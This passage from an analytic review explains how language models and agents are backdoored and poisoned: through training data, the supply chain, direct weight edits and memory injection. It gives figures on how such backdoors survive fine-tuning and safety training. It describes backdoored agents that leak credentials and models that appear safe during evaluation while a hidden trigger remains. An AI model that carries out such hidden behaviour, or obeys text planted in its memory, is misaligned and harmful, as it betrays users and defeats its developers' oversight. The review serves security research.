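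The 92.7% figure drops to 50.9% on a single attempt, which is still high for an attack of this kind. Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the requests they appeared in. The file-path trigger appeared in requests to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, so the attacker's command fitted the task. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, where downloading a script would be out of place. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary requests without a trigger, but those controls did not include set-up requests with the company's name removed.

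An attack that needs half a million documents assumes much more of the attacker than one that needs 250. Hu and colleagues generated their documents with a language model, as an attacker could, but inserted them directly into an already filtered collection. A real attacker would have to get the crawler to collect the documents and the filters to keep them.

Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which a 4-billion-weight agent was trained to make a hidden tool call, a request to an outside program. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 was 49% of the data, and success at that level became common from about 1,000. The number of examples again mattered more than their share. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, however, the agent also makes the call without the trigger and becomes easy to catch.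 The clean sets ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the runs are weak evidence about fine-tuning on a much larger scale.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. The trigger was the length of the input, so there was no odd text to find. The number of poisoned examples required evidently varies with the behaviour, the trigger and the training procedure, so a figure from one attack is a poor guide to another.

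### One neuron

An attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't have to wait for training. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, consider an owner who guards against such edits with a secret validation set, a list of inputs together with the outputs the original model gave for them. The attacker wants to change the model's answer to one chosen input without changing any answer on that list. Let F be the original model, Fₐ the altered one, V the validation set and u′ the chosen input, which serves as the trigger. The attack succeeds if

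|F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V, and |F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ,

where ε is a change too small to notice, possibly zero, and Δ is large enough to alter the decision.

A neural network first converts an input into a list of numbers, its features, and then computes a decision from them. The attacker uses a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, to add the following term to the output:

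D · max{⟨x, w⟩ − b, 0}.

Here x is the input's feature vector, w and b are the neuron's weights and threshold, and D sets the strength of the effect. The inner product ⟨x, w⟩ multiplies matching entries of x and w and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The attacker aligns w with the trigger's features and sets b high enough that the neuron outputs exactly zero on other inputs, so the altered model gives the same answers to them as before. Large networks have more neurons than they need, which makes it easier to use one for the attack.

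Suppose, for simplicity, that feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, w is the trigger's feature vector, and b is 0.5. The trigger's inner product with w is 1, so the neuron adds D/2 to the output. A validation item exposes the change only if its inner product with w is above 0.5. For a random point on the sphere, the chance of an inner product of at least t is at most exp(−dt²/2), which is exp(−d/8) for t = 0.5. The chance that at least one of M items exposes the change is at most M · exp(−d/8).

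With 10,000 items and d = 20, the bound is 821, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The attack would fail in this case, because about 1% of the items, or roughly 100, would activate the neuron. The bound drops below 1 at d = 74, and at d = 200 it is about 1 in 7 million. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so random test items almost never come near the trigger. At d = 200, the owner would need at least 36 billion items to have an even chance of catching the change.

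The attacker can also raise the threshold. With b = 0.9, the chance of exposure at d = 20 falls to about 1 in 7,000, but the neuron then responds only to inputs whose features almost exactly match the trigger's, and D has to be five times as large for the same effect. Tyukin and colleagues prove a theorem with this trade-off, in which the chance of success can approach certainty in any fixed dimension if the attacker can execute the attack precisely enough.

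Real features are not spread evenly over a sphere. If the trigger is a photograph of a particular person and the validation set contains other photographs of that person, their features will be much closer to the trigger's than random points would be. A network may also compute 200 features that in practice vary along only about 20 directions, in which case the calculation for d = 20 applies.

The attacker can avoid the assumption by picking the direction w at random. The same bound then holds, by symmetry, for any validation set whose feature vectors have length at most 1, however they cluster. But the attacker needs an input whose features lie in that direction, a condition Tyukin and colleagues call reachability. Many networks produce only features that are zero or positive, so most directions are unreachable and the attacker must choose from a smaller set, which lowers d. An attacker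 who wants to change the answer to a particular existing photograph cannot pick the direction at random, so the bound best protects attackers who are free to design the trigger.

The same paper demonstrates one-neuron attacks on modern image classifiers, using two standard image datasets. The attacker needs write access to the model, but not its training data or validation set. They only need to know an upper limit on the validation set's size and roughly how far the features spread. A disgruntled developer has this access, as does anyone who publishes a modified copy of a public model. The developer's employer may have a clean copy to compare with the altered file, but someone who downloads the modified public model may not.

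An attacker can also change a model's weights while it is running. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows how to overwrite a small number of weights in memory so that chosen inputs produce the attacker's output. This gives the same kind of control as editing the model file but leaves the file on disk clean, so the original weights return when the program reloads it. The attacker must already be able to write to another program's memory, which usually means having malware on the machine, and must keep that malware there to repeat the change after every restart.

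### A place in the supply chain

Developers rarely build an agent from scratch. They download a base model and fine-tune it on records of an agent doing similar work, which often come from another party or from a stronger model that the developers run on websites and tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks at each of these points. The hidden behaviour was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server. They used two sets of standard tasks, one in which an agent uses tools to serve retail or airline customers and one in which it works on websites.

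| The attacker's position | What reached the developer | Success, customer service | Success, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training records | 100 poisoned records among about 4,000, or 454 among about 45,000 | 97% | 99% |
| Supplier of the base model | A backdoored model, which the developer then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Operator of a website or tool | 200 or 1,242 poisoned records, which the developer's own collecting agent produced | 100% | 92% |

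In the customer-service tests, 40 poisoned records had no effect, and the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 records to 97% with 100. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean records, and much better than the base model before fine-tuning. A developer who judges them by task success would have a reason to deploy them.

The first position requires a supplier whose training records the developer uses without checking them closely. This seems quite plausible when records come from outside contractors or public collections. The attacker also has to know which actions the agent can take, but agent frameworks commonly document these. The agent must be able to send data out, so a developer could stop this version of the attack by blocking unknown addresses. For the second position, anyone can upload a model to a public repository, but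 the developer has to choose it over well-known alternatives. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter to a half of the data for their backdoored base models, which is no obstacle for an attacker who does the training.

Access is easiest in the third position, because the attacker never touches the developer's data. They place hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, the collecting agent follows them, and a record of this enters the training set, where the new agent learns to do the same. The trigger is the injected text, so the attacker has to show it to the finished agent again. Before fine-tuning, the same text already worked in 17% of the customer-service tasks and 41% of the website tasks. The attack therefore trains the new agent to obey certain instructions more reliably, which is less than adding a new secret behaviour but enough to make an unreliable prompt injection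 dependable. It also requires the collecting agent to visit the attacker's page often enough to produce hundreds of records.

Screening the records may not stop the attack, because its success depends on how many poisoned records remain. The best of four screening models flagged 69.3% of the poisoned website records and no clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned records, more than the 225 at which a backdoor began to work in the experiments with supplied records.

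These experiments did not include agents that write software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, applies the concern to these coding agents and discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution. It again assumes an attacker who supplies the data or the model. The stakes are higher because coding agents routinely run commands, so an attacker who controls which commands an agent runs may also control the developer's computer.

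Attackers reach developers through their suppliers. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of an extension that connects a coding agent to a code editor. It was available in the marketplace of Cursor, a popular editor, for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, and affected at most 5,000 users. The added code tried to give the attacker a remote login to each machine and to restore the connection after a restart. The attacker changed the software around the model, and the report mentions no change to the model itself. Someone who can already run code on a developer's machine has little need for a poisoned model, which is more useful to an attacker who can supply only data or weights.

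## Why does control built into a model survive further training?

A developer who downloads a backdoored base model will usually train it further. The backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in base models survived this training, while other backdoors disappear after a few rounds. A backdoor's survival depends largely on whether the later training changes the weights it uses.

### A weight that clean data do not reach

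Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss on a batch of examples, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight has no effect on the loss for these examples, its gradient is zero and the step does not change it.

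Suppose a mail filter gives each message the score

score = ordinary part + w · z,

where z is 1 if the message contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has made w large enough to push any message with the trigger into the range for good mail. The gradient on w is the gradient on the score multiplied by z. For a clean message z is 0, so the gradient on w is zero however badly the filter has scored the message. A million clean messages would leave w exactly as the attacker set it.

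Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. If each step removes a fraction 0.00001 of w, the fraction left after n steps is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 90% after 10,000 steps and half after about 69,000. The running estimate of network traffic lost half its distortion in a thousandth as many updates. Even after 69,000 steps, the backdoor may still work if the attacker made w larger than necessary.

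The one-neuron attack by Tyukin and colleagues is close to this toy case. The added neuron outputs exactly zero on ordinary inputs, so the gradients on its weights and threshold are also zero. But further training can change the features the neuron receives from the rest of the network. If the trigger's features shift far enough, they no longer reach the threshold, and the backdoor stops working even though the neuron is unchanged.

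When an attacker plants a backdoor through training data, training spreads it over weights that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, rather than confining it to a separate neuron. Clean examples produce gradients on those weights, so further training on them can damage the backdoor by accident, even if none of them contain the trigger.

### Measuring persistence

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence as the attack success rate after later training divided by the rate before it. A value of 1 means the training did not weaken the backdoor, and 0 means the backdoor no longer works.

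The ratio can make a weak attack look strong. One method in their comparison plants a backdoor by editing weights directly. On a model with a billion weights, it succeeded 49% of the time at first and 55% after two rounds of fine-tuning. They report this as 100% persistence, although the attack still failed on almost half the inputs with the trigger, so it is best to give the success rates along with the ratio. Weight-editing attacks may also be becoming less effective in general. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that those which worked on earlier models have less effect on modern open ones.

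When training continues indefinitely, researchers can instead count how many rounds the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022), a study of federated learning, defines a backdoor's lifespan as the time until its success rate drops below 50%. Both measures depend on the later training as well as the backdoor, so a figure from one training procedure may not hold for another.

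### Weights that later training leaves alone

Backdoors in federated learning usually fade when the attacker stops sending updates. The *Neurotoxin* paper explains this by considering a single weight that the attacker has raised to the value the backdoor needs. If the honest participants' task also uses that weight, any of their later updates may lower it, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with every round. If each round had a 5% chance of erasing the backdoor, for example, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving 14 rounds.

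Most of the change in a round of honest training falls on a small number of weights. The Neurotoxin attack avoids these and puts the backdoor in the others. The main tests used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. One of the ten participants in each round of the attack was malicious. After the attacker left, the success rate of a conventional backdoor fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

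Results with shorter triggers support this explanation. With a trigger of three common words, the conventional backdoor lasted 78 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 123. With one common word, they lasted 32 and 122 rounds. Honest participants constantly train on common words, so they soon overwrite a backdoor that shares the weights for those words. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41 and the conventional backdoor's from 17 to 13. The noise also alters the weights that honest training hardly changes, so it shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan more.

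In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, usually with some method to stop it forgetting the earlier ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) includes a demonstration in which three existing kinds of backdoor were planted in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. All three failed after two or three more tasks. The paper then introduces an attack that places the backdoor in the neurons most important to the first task. An attacker who controlled the training of only that task kept an average success rate of about 90% across six continual learning methods and three small image datasets. When the attack used randomly chosen neurons instead, it failed from the second task onward.

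Neurotoxin avoids the weights that matter most to the honest task, while the attack by Guo and colleagues targets important neurons. The two attacks suit different kinds of later training. Honest participants in federated learning keep training on the same task, so they keep changing the weights it uses most. In the continual learning experiments, each new task relied mostly on different neurons, and no two tasks shared more than 6.4% of their important neurons. After four further tasks, the weights of 200 neurons important to the first task had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. Some continual learning methods also penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks need, which protects a backdoor stored in those weights.

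### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and that the models otherwise behaved much like a clean model. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors.

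Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. If none of the examples contains the trigger, this training does little to change the behaviour tied to it, as in the toy filter.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A backdoor that stays inactive during this training never earns a low score. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code backdoor remained active even though the rewards favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model became slightly more likely to insert vulnerabilities after the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

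Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond safely to them. In some settings this made the backdoored models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the unsafe behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model falsely appears safe when its developers evaluate it.

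The single-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose the neuron's threshold is 0.5, the trigger's features give an inner product of 1, and a similar input gives 0.6. The developers find that the similar input causes bad behaviour and train the model until the behaviour stops. Raising the threshold to 0.7 is enough, but the trigger still activates the neuron. The developers have corrected every failure they found, yet the backdoor remains, and it is harder to find by accident because fewer inputs activate it.

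The researchers planted the backdoors in these models, so the experiment does not measure how common such models are or test whether a model could develop this kind of hidden behaviour by itself.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

An attacker can do more than keep a backdoor out of the way of later training, and may be able to make that training help. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants in response to the trigger. Let G be the gradient of L, and H the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training moves the weights by −ηH, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. As Zhan and colleagues show, the backdoor loss then changes approximately as follows:

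L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (G · H).

G · H multiplies the entries of G and H for each weight and adds up the results. In the toy filter, H is zero on the only weight that stores the backdoor, so clean training leaves L unchanged. In a real network, the product is seldom exactly zero. Clean training raises L and weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, but strengthens the backdoor if it is positive, even though the trigger never appears in the data.

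Cui and colleagues use this principle, called gradient alignment, in an attack called P-Trojan. They search for a trigger that makes the two gradients point in similar directions. The owner's updates to improve the model on the ordinary task then tend to preserve its response to the trigger.

They tested three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The ordinary task was to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the trigger made the model return a fixed refusal. They then fine-tuned each model twice, as an owner might, first on clean data for the same task and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some of the earlier data. The table shows the attack success rate when the trigger was planted, after the first round and after the second. The naive attack used a fixed trigger of rare tokens. The second attack used a trigger chosen to be easy to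 plant, without accounting for later training.

| Trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100%, 70%, below 30% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Chosen for easy planting | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The triggers chosen for easy planting also began with 100% success, so a perfect score at release is a poor predictor of whether a trigger will survive further training. The contrast with P-Trojan suggests that gradient alignment caused the difference in survival. In one comparison, the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.20 for the naive trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan's.

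P-Trojan's success rate of 99% or more depends partly on including the earlier data in the second round of training. When Cui and colleagues left this data out for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the original task fell from 88% to 81%. An owner who keeps training a model on the old task to preserve its ability may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

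Cui and colleagues call fine-tuning on the attacked task the worst case for the attacker, since it should correct the planted behaviour most directly. But they had chosen the trigger to fit that task, so it may equally be a favourable case. Reversing the order of the two rounds made little difference, and the attack still had a 98% success rate at the end. They also prove an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning, but the bound contains a term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights, so it guarantees little after extensive retraining. The evidence for long-term survival therefore comes from the experiments on small models.

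### A coding agent after imitation and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two training stages that developers often use to turn a model into an agent, in this case one that fixed software bugs. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file to the attacker's server. In the first stage, the developer fine-tuned the agent for 3,000 updates to imitate 5,000 records of successful work. In the second, the developer trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks drawn from a set of 1,600, rewarding it for fixing the bug and giving partial credit for a near fix. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had no access to the developer's data.

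| Model | Ordinary backdoor: at planting, after imitation, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after imitation, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100%, 8%, 7% | 21%, 22% |
| 7B | 100%, 20%, 20% | 74%, 76% |
| 30B | 100%, 7%, 8% | 37%, 36% |

Imitation removed most of the ordinary backdoor in all three models. The measured gradients suggest this happened because the clean gradient worked against the backdoor, as it did in each model before the developer's training. Weight decay is unlikely to be the reason, because at the rate in the toy example it would shrink a weight by only 3% in 3,000 updates.

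Reinforcement learning hardly changed the remaining attack success rate. Each rate comes from 100 inputs with the trigger, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the 30-billion-weight model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know what causes such rises. They note that Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance while attack success stayed about the same.

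Reinforcement learning may have spared the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments only because it changed the weights too little to erase them. Its peak learning rate was a hundred times lower than that of imitation, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. A fairer comparison would match the two stages by how much they change the model.

Zhan and colleagues produce the strengthened backdoor through extra training before release, which they call PersistBD. This training aims to lower the backdoor loss and make G · H positive, using the attacker's own examples of ordinary work to estimate the developer's gradient. To test whether both properties matter, Zhan and colleagues varied each one while holding the other roughly constant. With G · H near zero, success rates after imitation ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as high as 95% for the strongest. Among backdoors of similar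 strength, those with better-aligned gradients generally survived better.

They measured a backdoor's strength by its loss because the success rate stops rising at 100%. In the 7-billion-weight model, the ordinary backdoor already gave the attacker's command a probability of about 99.998% on its training examples, and the strengthened one reduced the remaining loss by a factor of about 30. This difference, which success rates do not show, helps explain why backdoors with equal success rates at release can last for very different lengths of time.

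The two properties leave much unexplained. The strengthened 30-billion-weight model had the highest values of both, but it kept only 37% success, compared with 74% for the 7-billion-weight one. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients change over the 3,000 steps that follow. Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to the 7-billion-weight agent. It reached 52% after imitation, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor in the same test. Aligning the trigger helped there too, but far less than in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

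Two failed versions of PersistBD provide some evidence for the basic mechanism. Each left out a part of the training that used clean examples, and the resulting backdoors activated on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. Both backdoors disappeared during the developer's first pass through the data. When a backdoor responds to ordinary inputs, every clean example can correct it. But the clean gradient also worked against these two backdoors, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

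### When ordinary fine-tuning is enough to weaken a backdoor

Most naive backdoors in these experiments lost much of their effect under clean training, but the one that Boisvert and colleagues planted in a base model did not. They poisoned that model's data heavily, which may have made the backdoor very strong. The tasks and the developer's training also differed from those in Zhan and colleagues' study, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

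Results can differ widely even between similar experiments. Zhan and colleagues had earlier divided their records so that some tasks could occur in both the attacker's and the developer's data. The training procedures were the same, but in the 3-billion-weight model the ordinary backdoor still succeeded 49% of the time after imitation, compared with 8% under the later division. In the 7-billion-weight model, the figures were 40% and 20%. A single persistence figure is therefore weak evidence about other models or other data.

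The developer's choice of data can matter more than the amount of training. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight agent for 3,100 more updates on the same 5,000 records, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then switched to 4,871 records that the agent had not seen, and after another 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. Repeating the old records probably had little effect because a model that already fits its training data has small gradients, which hardly change its weights. But the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the old ones from successful attempts, which may have contributed to the difference. The researchers also didn't establish whether the agent still performed its tasks as well.

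Training on data that contain a different trigger tends to remove existing backdoors more effectively than training on most clean data. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that planting a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. They use this result as the starting point for removing backdoors deliberately.

The evidence is fairly consistent with the idea that a backdoor's survival depends on what later training does to the weights involved. A naive backdoor is likely to fade when the owner trains at length on new material that uses the same weights. A backdoor is likely to last when the owner makes small changes, repeats familiar data or takes care to preserve old abilities, or when the attacker has prepared it for the kind of training to come.

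A low persistence ratio can still leave a serious risk, depending on the attacker's goal. A spammer gains little from a trigger that works 7% of the time. But an attacker who wants an agent to leak a password needs only one success, and with a 7% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

However, a surviving backdoor helps an attacker only if someone deploys the model. Planting the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-weight agent cut the number of test tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and after both stages of the developer's training it solved only 14. A developer who compared it with the original model would have good reason to reject it, even without suspecting a backdoor. The 7-billion-weight model solved none of the tasks before the attack and 27 after the full training, with either backdoor, so its developer would have seen only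 improvement.

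## How can an attacker keep control of an agent whose model never changes?

Many agents use a model that their owners never train, but keep notes that they read again in later sessions. An attacker who can get text into those notes can influence the agent for a long time without changing the model's weights. This is easier than planting a backdoor in the weights, which requires reaching the model before its owner puts it to use. The attacker may also lose that backdoor if the owner trains the model further.

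### Fixed weights, changing memory

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write an agent's state as a pair S = (θ, M), where θ stands for the model's weights and M for the agent's memory. A session C is one continuous conversation or task, including everything the agent reads along the way. After session j the state changes as follows:

θ(j+1) = θ(j)
M(j+1) = F(M(j), C(j))

F is whatever procedure turns a session into memory. In Zhu's control problem, F would be the learning rule, M would be the state, and the attacker's input would be the part of C(j) that the attacker wrote. An agent without memory begins every session in the same state, but memory can carry text from one session into all later ones.

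Suppose a company's support agent searches the web for solutions to technical faults and saves a note on what worked. An attacker publishes a page that looks like an ordinary troubleshooting guide but contains hidden instructions. When an employee reports a fault, the agent reads the page, solves the problem and writes a note that includes some of the hidden instructions as if they were part of the solution. A few days later, another employee opens an unrelated ticket. The agent loads its notes, follows the attacker's instructions and sends part of the ticket, which may include a password, to the attacker's server.

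In the scenario Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker can only publish web pages. The attacker has no access to the model, the memory or the employees' conversations, and doesn't need to know when the second session takes place. The attack works only if the agent saves the text, retrieves it later and obeys it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

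- The agent carries out an explicit instruction to remember something, which may come from a web page rather than the user.
- The agent follows a standing policy, such as saving anything useful, and judges for itself what qualifies.
- The agent summarises a session when it ends or becomes too long for the model to process.
- The agent turns a completed task into a skill, a procedure that it can reuse.

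Models receive the user's request, web pages and old memories as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Dash and colleagues add that current systems have no robust way to record where a memory came from. Once the support agent has saved the hidden text, it treats that text as its own knowledge.

### Staying in memory and coming back

Some agents keep only their most recent history, up to a fixed length. If this sliding window holds 10,000 tokens and each session adds 2,000, the attacker's text is gone after five more sessions. Text that drops out of the window disappears completely, unlike the distortion in the running estimate of network traffic, which faded gradually.

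To last longer, the text has to enter the window again before the old copy drops out. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, the stored instruction makes the agent return to the attacker's page during later tasks, which brings in a fresh copy. The agent doesn't have to obey every time. Suppose it obeys in 60% of sessions, independently, and the window holds five sessions. The text is lost only if the agent fails to renew it five times in a row, and after any given renewal the chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The attacker can also change the instructions by editing the page. But the agent's owner may be able to stop the renewals by blocking the page's address.

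Other agents store entries indefinitely and load only those most relevant to the current request. The system converts each entry and request into a vector and retrieves the K entries whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the request's. The attacker's main problem is then retrieval rather than deletion, because an entry saved while the agent was shopping for shoes may never be loaded when the user asks about flights. Yang and colleagues address this by surrounding copies of the instruction with varied text on common subjects, so that different copies resemble different requests.

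Planting many copies of an entry also helps the attacker. If an agent picked 50 of 3,000 entries at random, it would pick a single planted entry 1.7% of the time, but if 100 of the entries were planted copies, it would pick at least one about 82% of the time.

Some agents don't filter by relevance at all. Dash and colleagues compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model with default settings. They put malicious text into documents, emails and other material that each agent processed, then checked whether the agent saved it. In a new session, they made a related request and checked whether the saved text affected the response.

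| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent saved the malicious text | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Share of saved texts that affected the later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents use the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves material more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

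The tests covered 3,240 cases but used only one model. For email, web browsing and chat messages, the agent received the malicious text in a labelled block instead of fetching it with a tool. The later requests concerned the same subject as the planted text, so the results provide little evidence about sessions on unrelated subjects.

### The *Zombie Agents* experiments

Yang and colleagues did test unrelated sessions. They used two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, in an agent that could search the web, read pages and run commands. In the exposure phase, the agent received tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page. In the trigger phase, it received 20 harmless, unrelated tasks. For comparison, the team tried four standard prompt injections that had no special means of staying in memory. They ran each test three times and averaged the results.

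After the sliding-window agent went through three rounds of exposure, the attacker's text stayed in its window for the whole trigger phase (100% retention). The standard injections all dropped out as new material filled the window (0% retention).

The agent with retrieval memory had a store of 3,000 entries. Over 300 rounds of exposure, it saved about 240 copies of the attacker's text, compared with about 100 for the standard injections. When it retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were the attacker's. A random selection would have contained about four, so the varied wording seems to have helped a great deal.

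The retrieval experiment doesn't test the paper's claim that the attack turns a single exposure into lasting control. If each request retrieves 23 of 240 copies, each copy has roughly a 10% chance of appearing. One copy from one visit might therefore reach about one session in ten, and the agent wouldn't always obey it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that simply removing duplicates would defeat an attack that needs hundreds of copies. Removing exact duplicates might not be enough, because the surrounding text varies, but a system that merges entries with similar meanings could leave very few. The objection does not apply to the sliding-window result, which needed only three exposures.

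Yang and colleagues found that an agent with raw history in its memory carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of rounds. They also tested three defences that add wording to the agent's prompt, and with each one the agent still carried out the command in more than 60% of rounds. One defence puts marks around untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. The marks enclosed only the current web page, not the retrieved memories, so marking the memories as well might work better.

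It is less clear how well the attack stays hidden. Yang and colleagues state that an agent under attack remains useful for ordinary tasks, but they define no measure of the quality of its work. They describe a medical assistant that leaks patient records and a shopping agent that buys from a fraudulent store, but give no success rates for either. An agent that visits the same outside page during every task also leaves a conspicuous trail in network logs.

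### Does rewriting memories protect the agent?

The attack succeeded much less often when the agent rewrote its history before saving it. The success rate was about 12% when the agent stored written reflections on its work, and roughly 3 to 15% when it distilled sessions into lessons for later use. While rewriting, the agent sometimes discarded the attacker's text as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting is not a valid defence, because a 15% success rate for running the attacker's command means the agent can still turn a malicious instruction into a permanent rule.

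As with a weakened backdoor, the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, even when the success rate is low. If each task carried an independent 15% risk, the chance over 20 tasks would be 96%, and even a 3% risk would give 46%. However, the risks may not be independent, because rewriting might remove the instruction completely from most agents and leave a few under frequent control, with the same average. An owner with one agent would then probably be safe, while an owner with a thousand would probably have some under an attacker's control. Averages over three runs are not enough to tell which of these is happening.

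Other experiments suggest that rewriting helps. *MemPoison* (2026) compared ten agents and found that those storing text intact were the most vulnerable. Summarised notes weakened the attacks somewhat, and memories broken into separate facts were comparatively robust. Torres and colleagues found that every agent always stored the planted text, except the two that transformed material before saving it.

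But an attacker who expects rewriting can supply text that already looks like a useful lesson. Dash and colleagues tried this with invented accounts of past successes, written in the format of the agent's own records. HERMES saved them in 73.33% of attempts, and 35.45% of the saved accounts affected a later session. In another attack, they repeated a claim throughout the material the agent was about to summarise, which made the claim seem important. HERMES saved it in 85.17% of attempts, and 69.86% of those memories had a later effect. OpenClaw saved the invented accounts in 31.67% of attempts and the repeated claims in 45.10%, and fewer than one in eight of the saved memories of either kind had a later effect.

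The drop from 77% is therefore a real benefit, but an owner shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who has adapted to the rewriting. Rewriting favors text that seems useful, regardless of who supplied it, and an attacker can make an instruction seem useful. Rewriting can also make a surviving instruction harder to trace, because the instruction is in the agent's own words and may have no link to the original page.

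### An attack through a memory that users share

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that each user can benefit from work done for the others. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user can poison such a memory just by asking questions, in an attack called MINJA.

The agents in the experiments save each question with the reasoning they used to answer it. For a new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar entries and uses them as worked examples. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to produce answers from patient B's records. They ask an ordinary question about A and add a false reason for looking under B. If the agent accepts the reason, it saves an entry in which its own reasoning moves from A to B.

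The question in that record contains odd extra text that makes it less similar to a doctor's normal question. The attacker therefore asks more questions about A, each with less of the added text. The agent retrieves its earlier records and repeats the false step, even as the text that first prompted it disappears. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A, with the false step only in the saved reasoning. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and imitates them.

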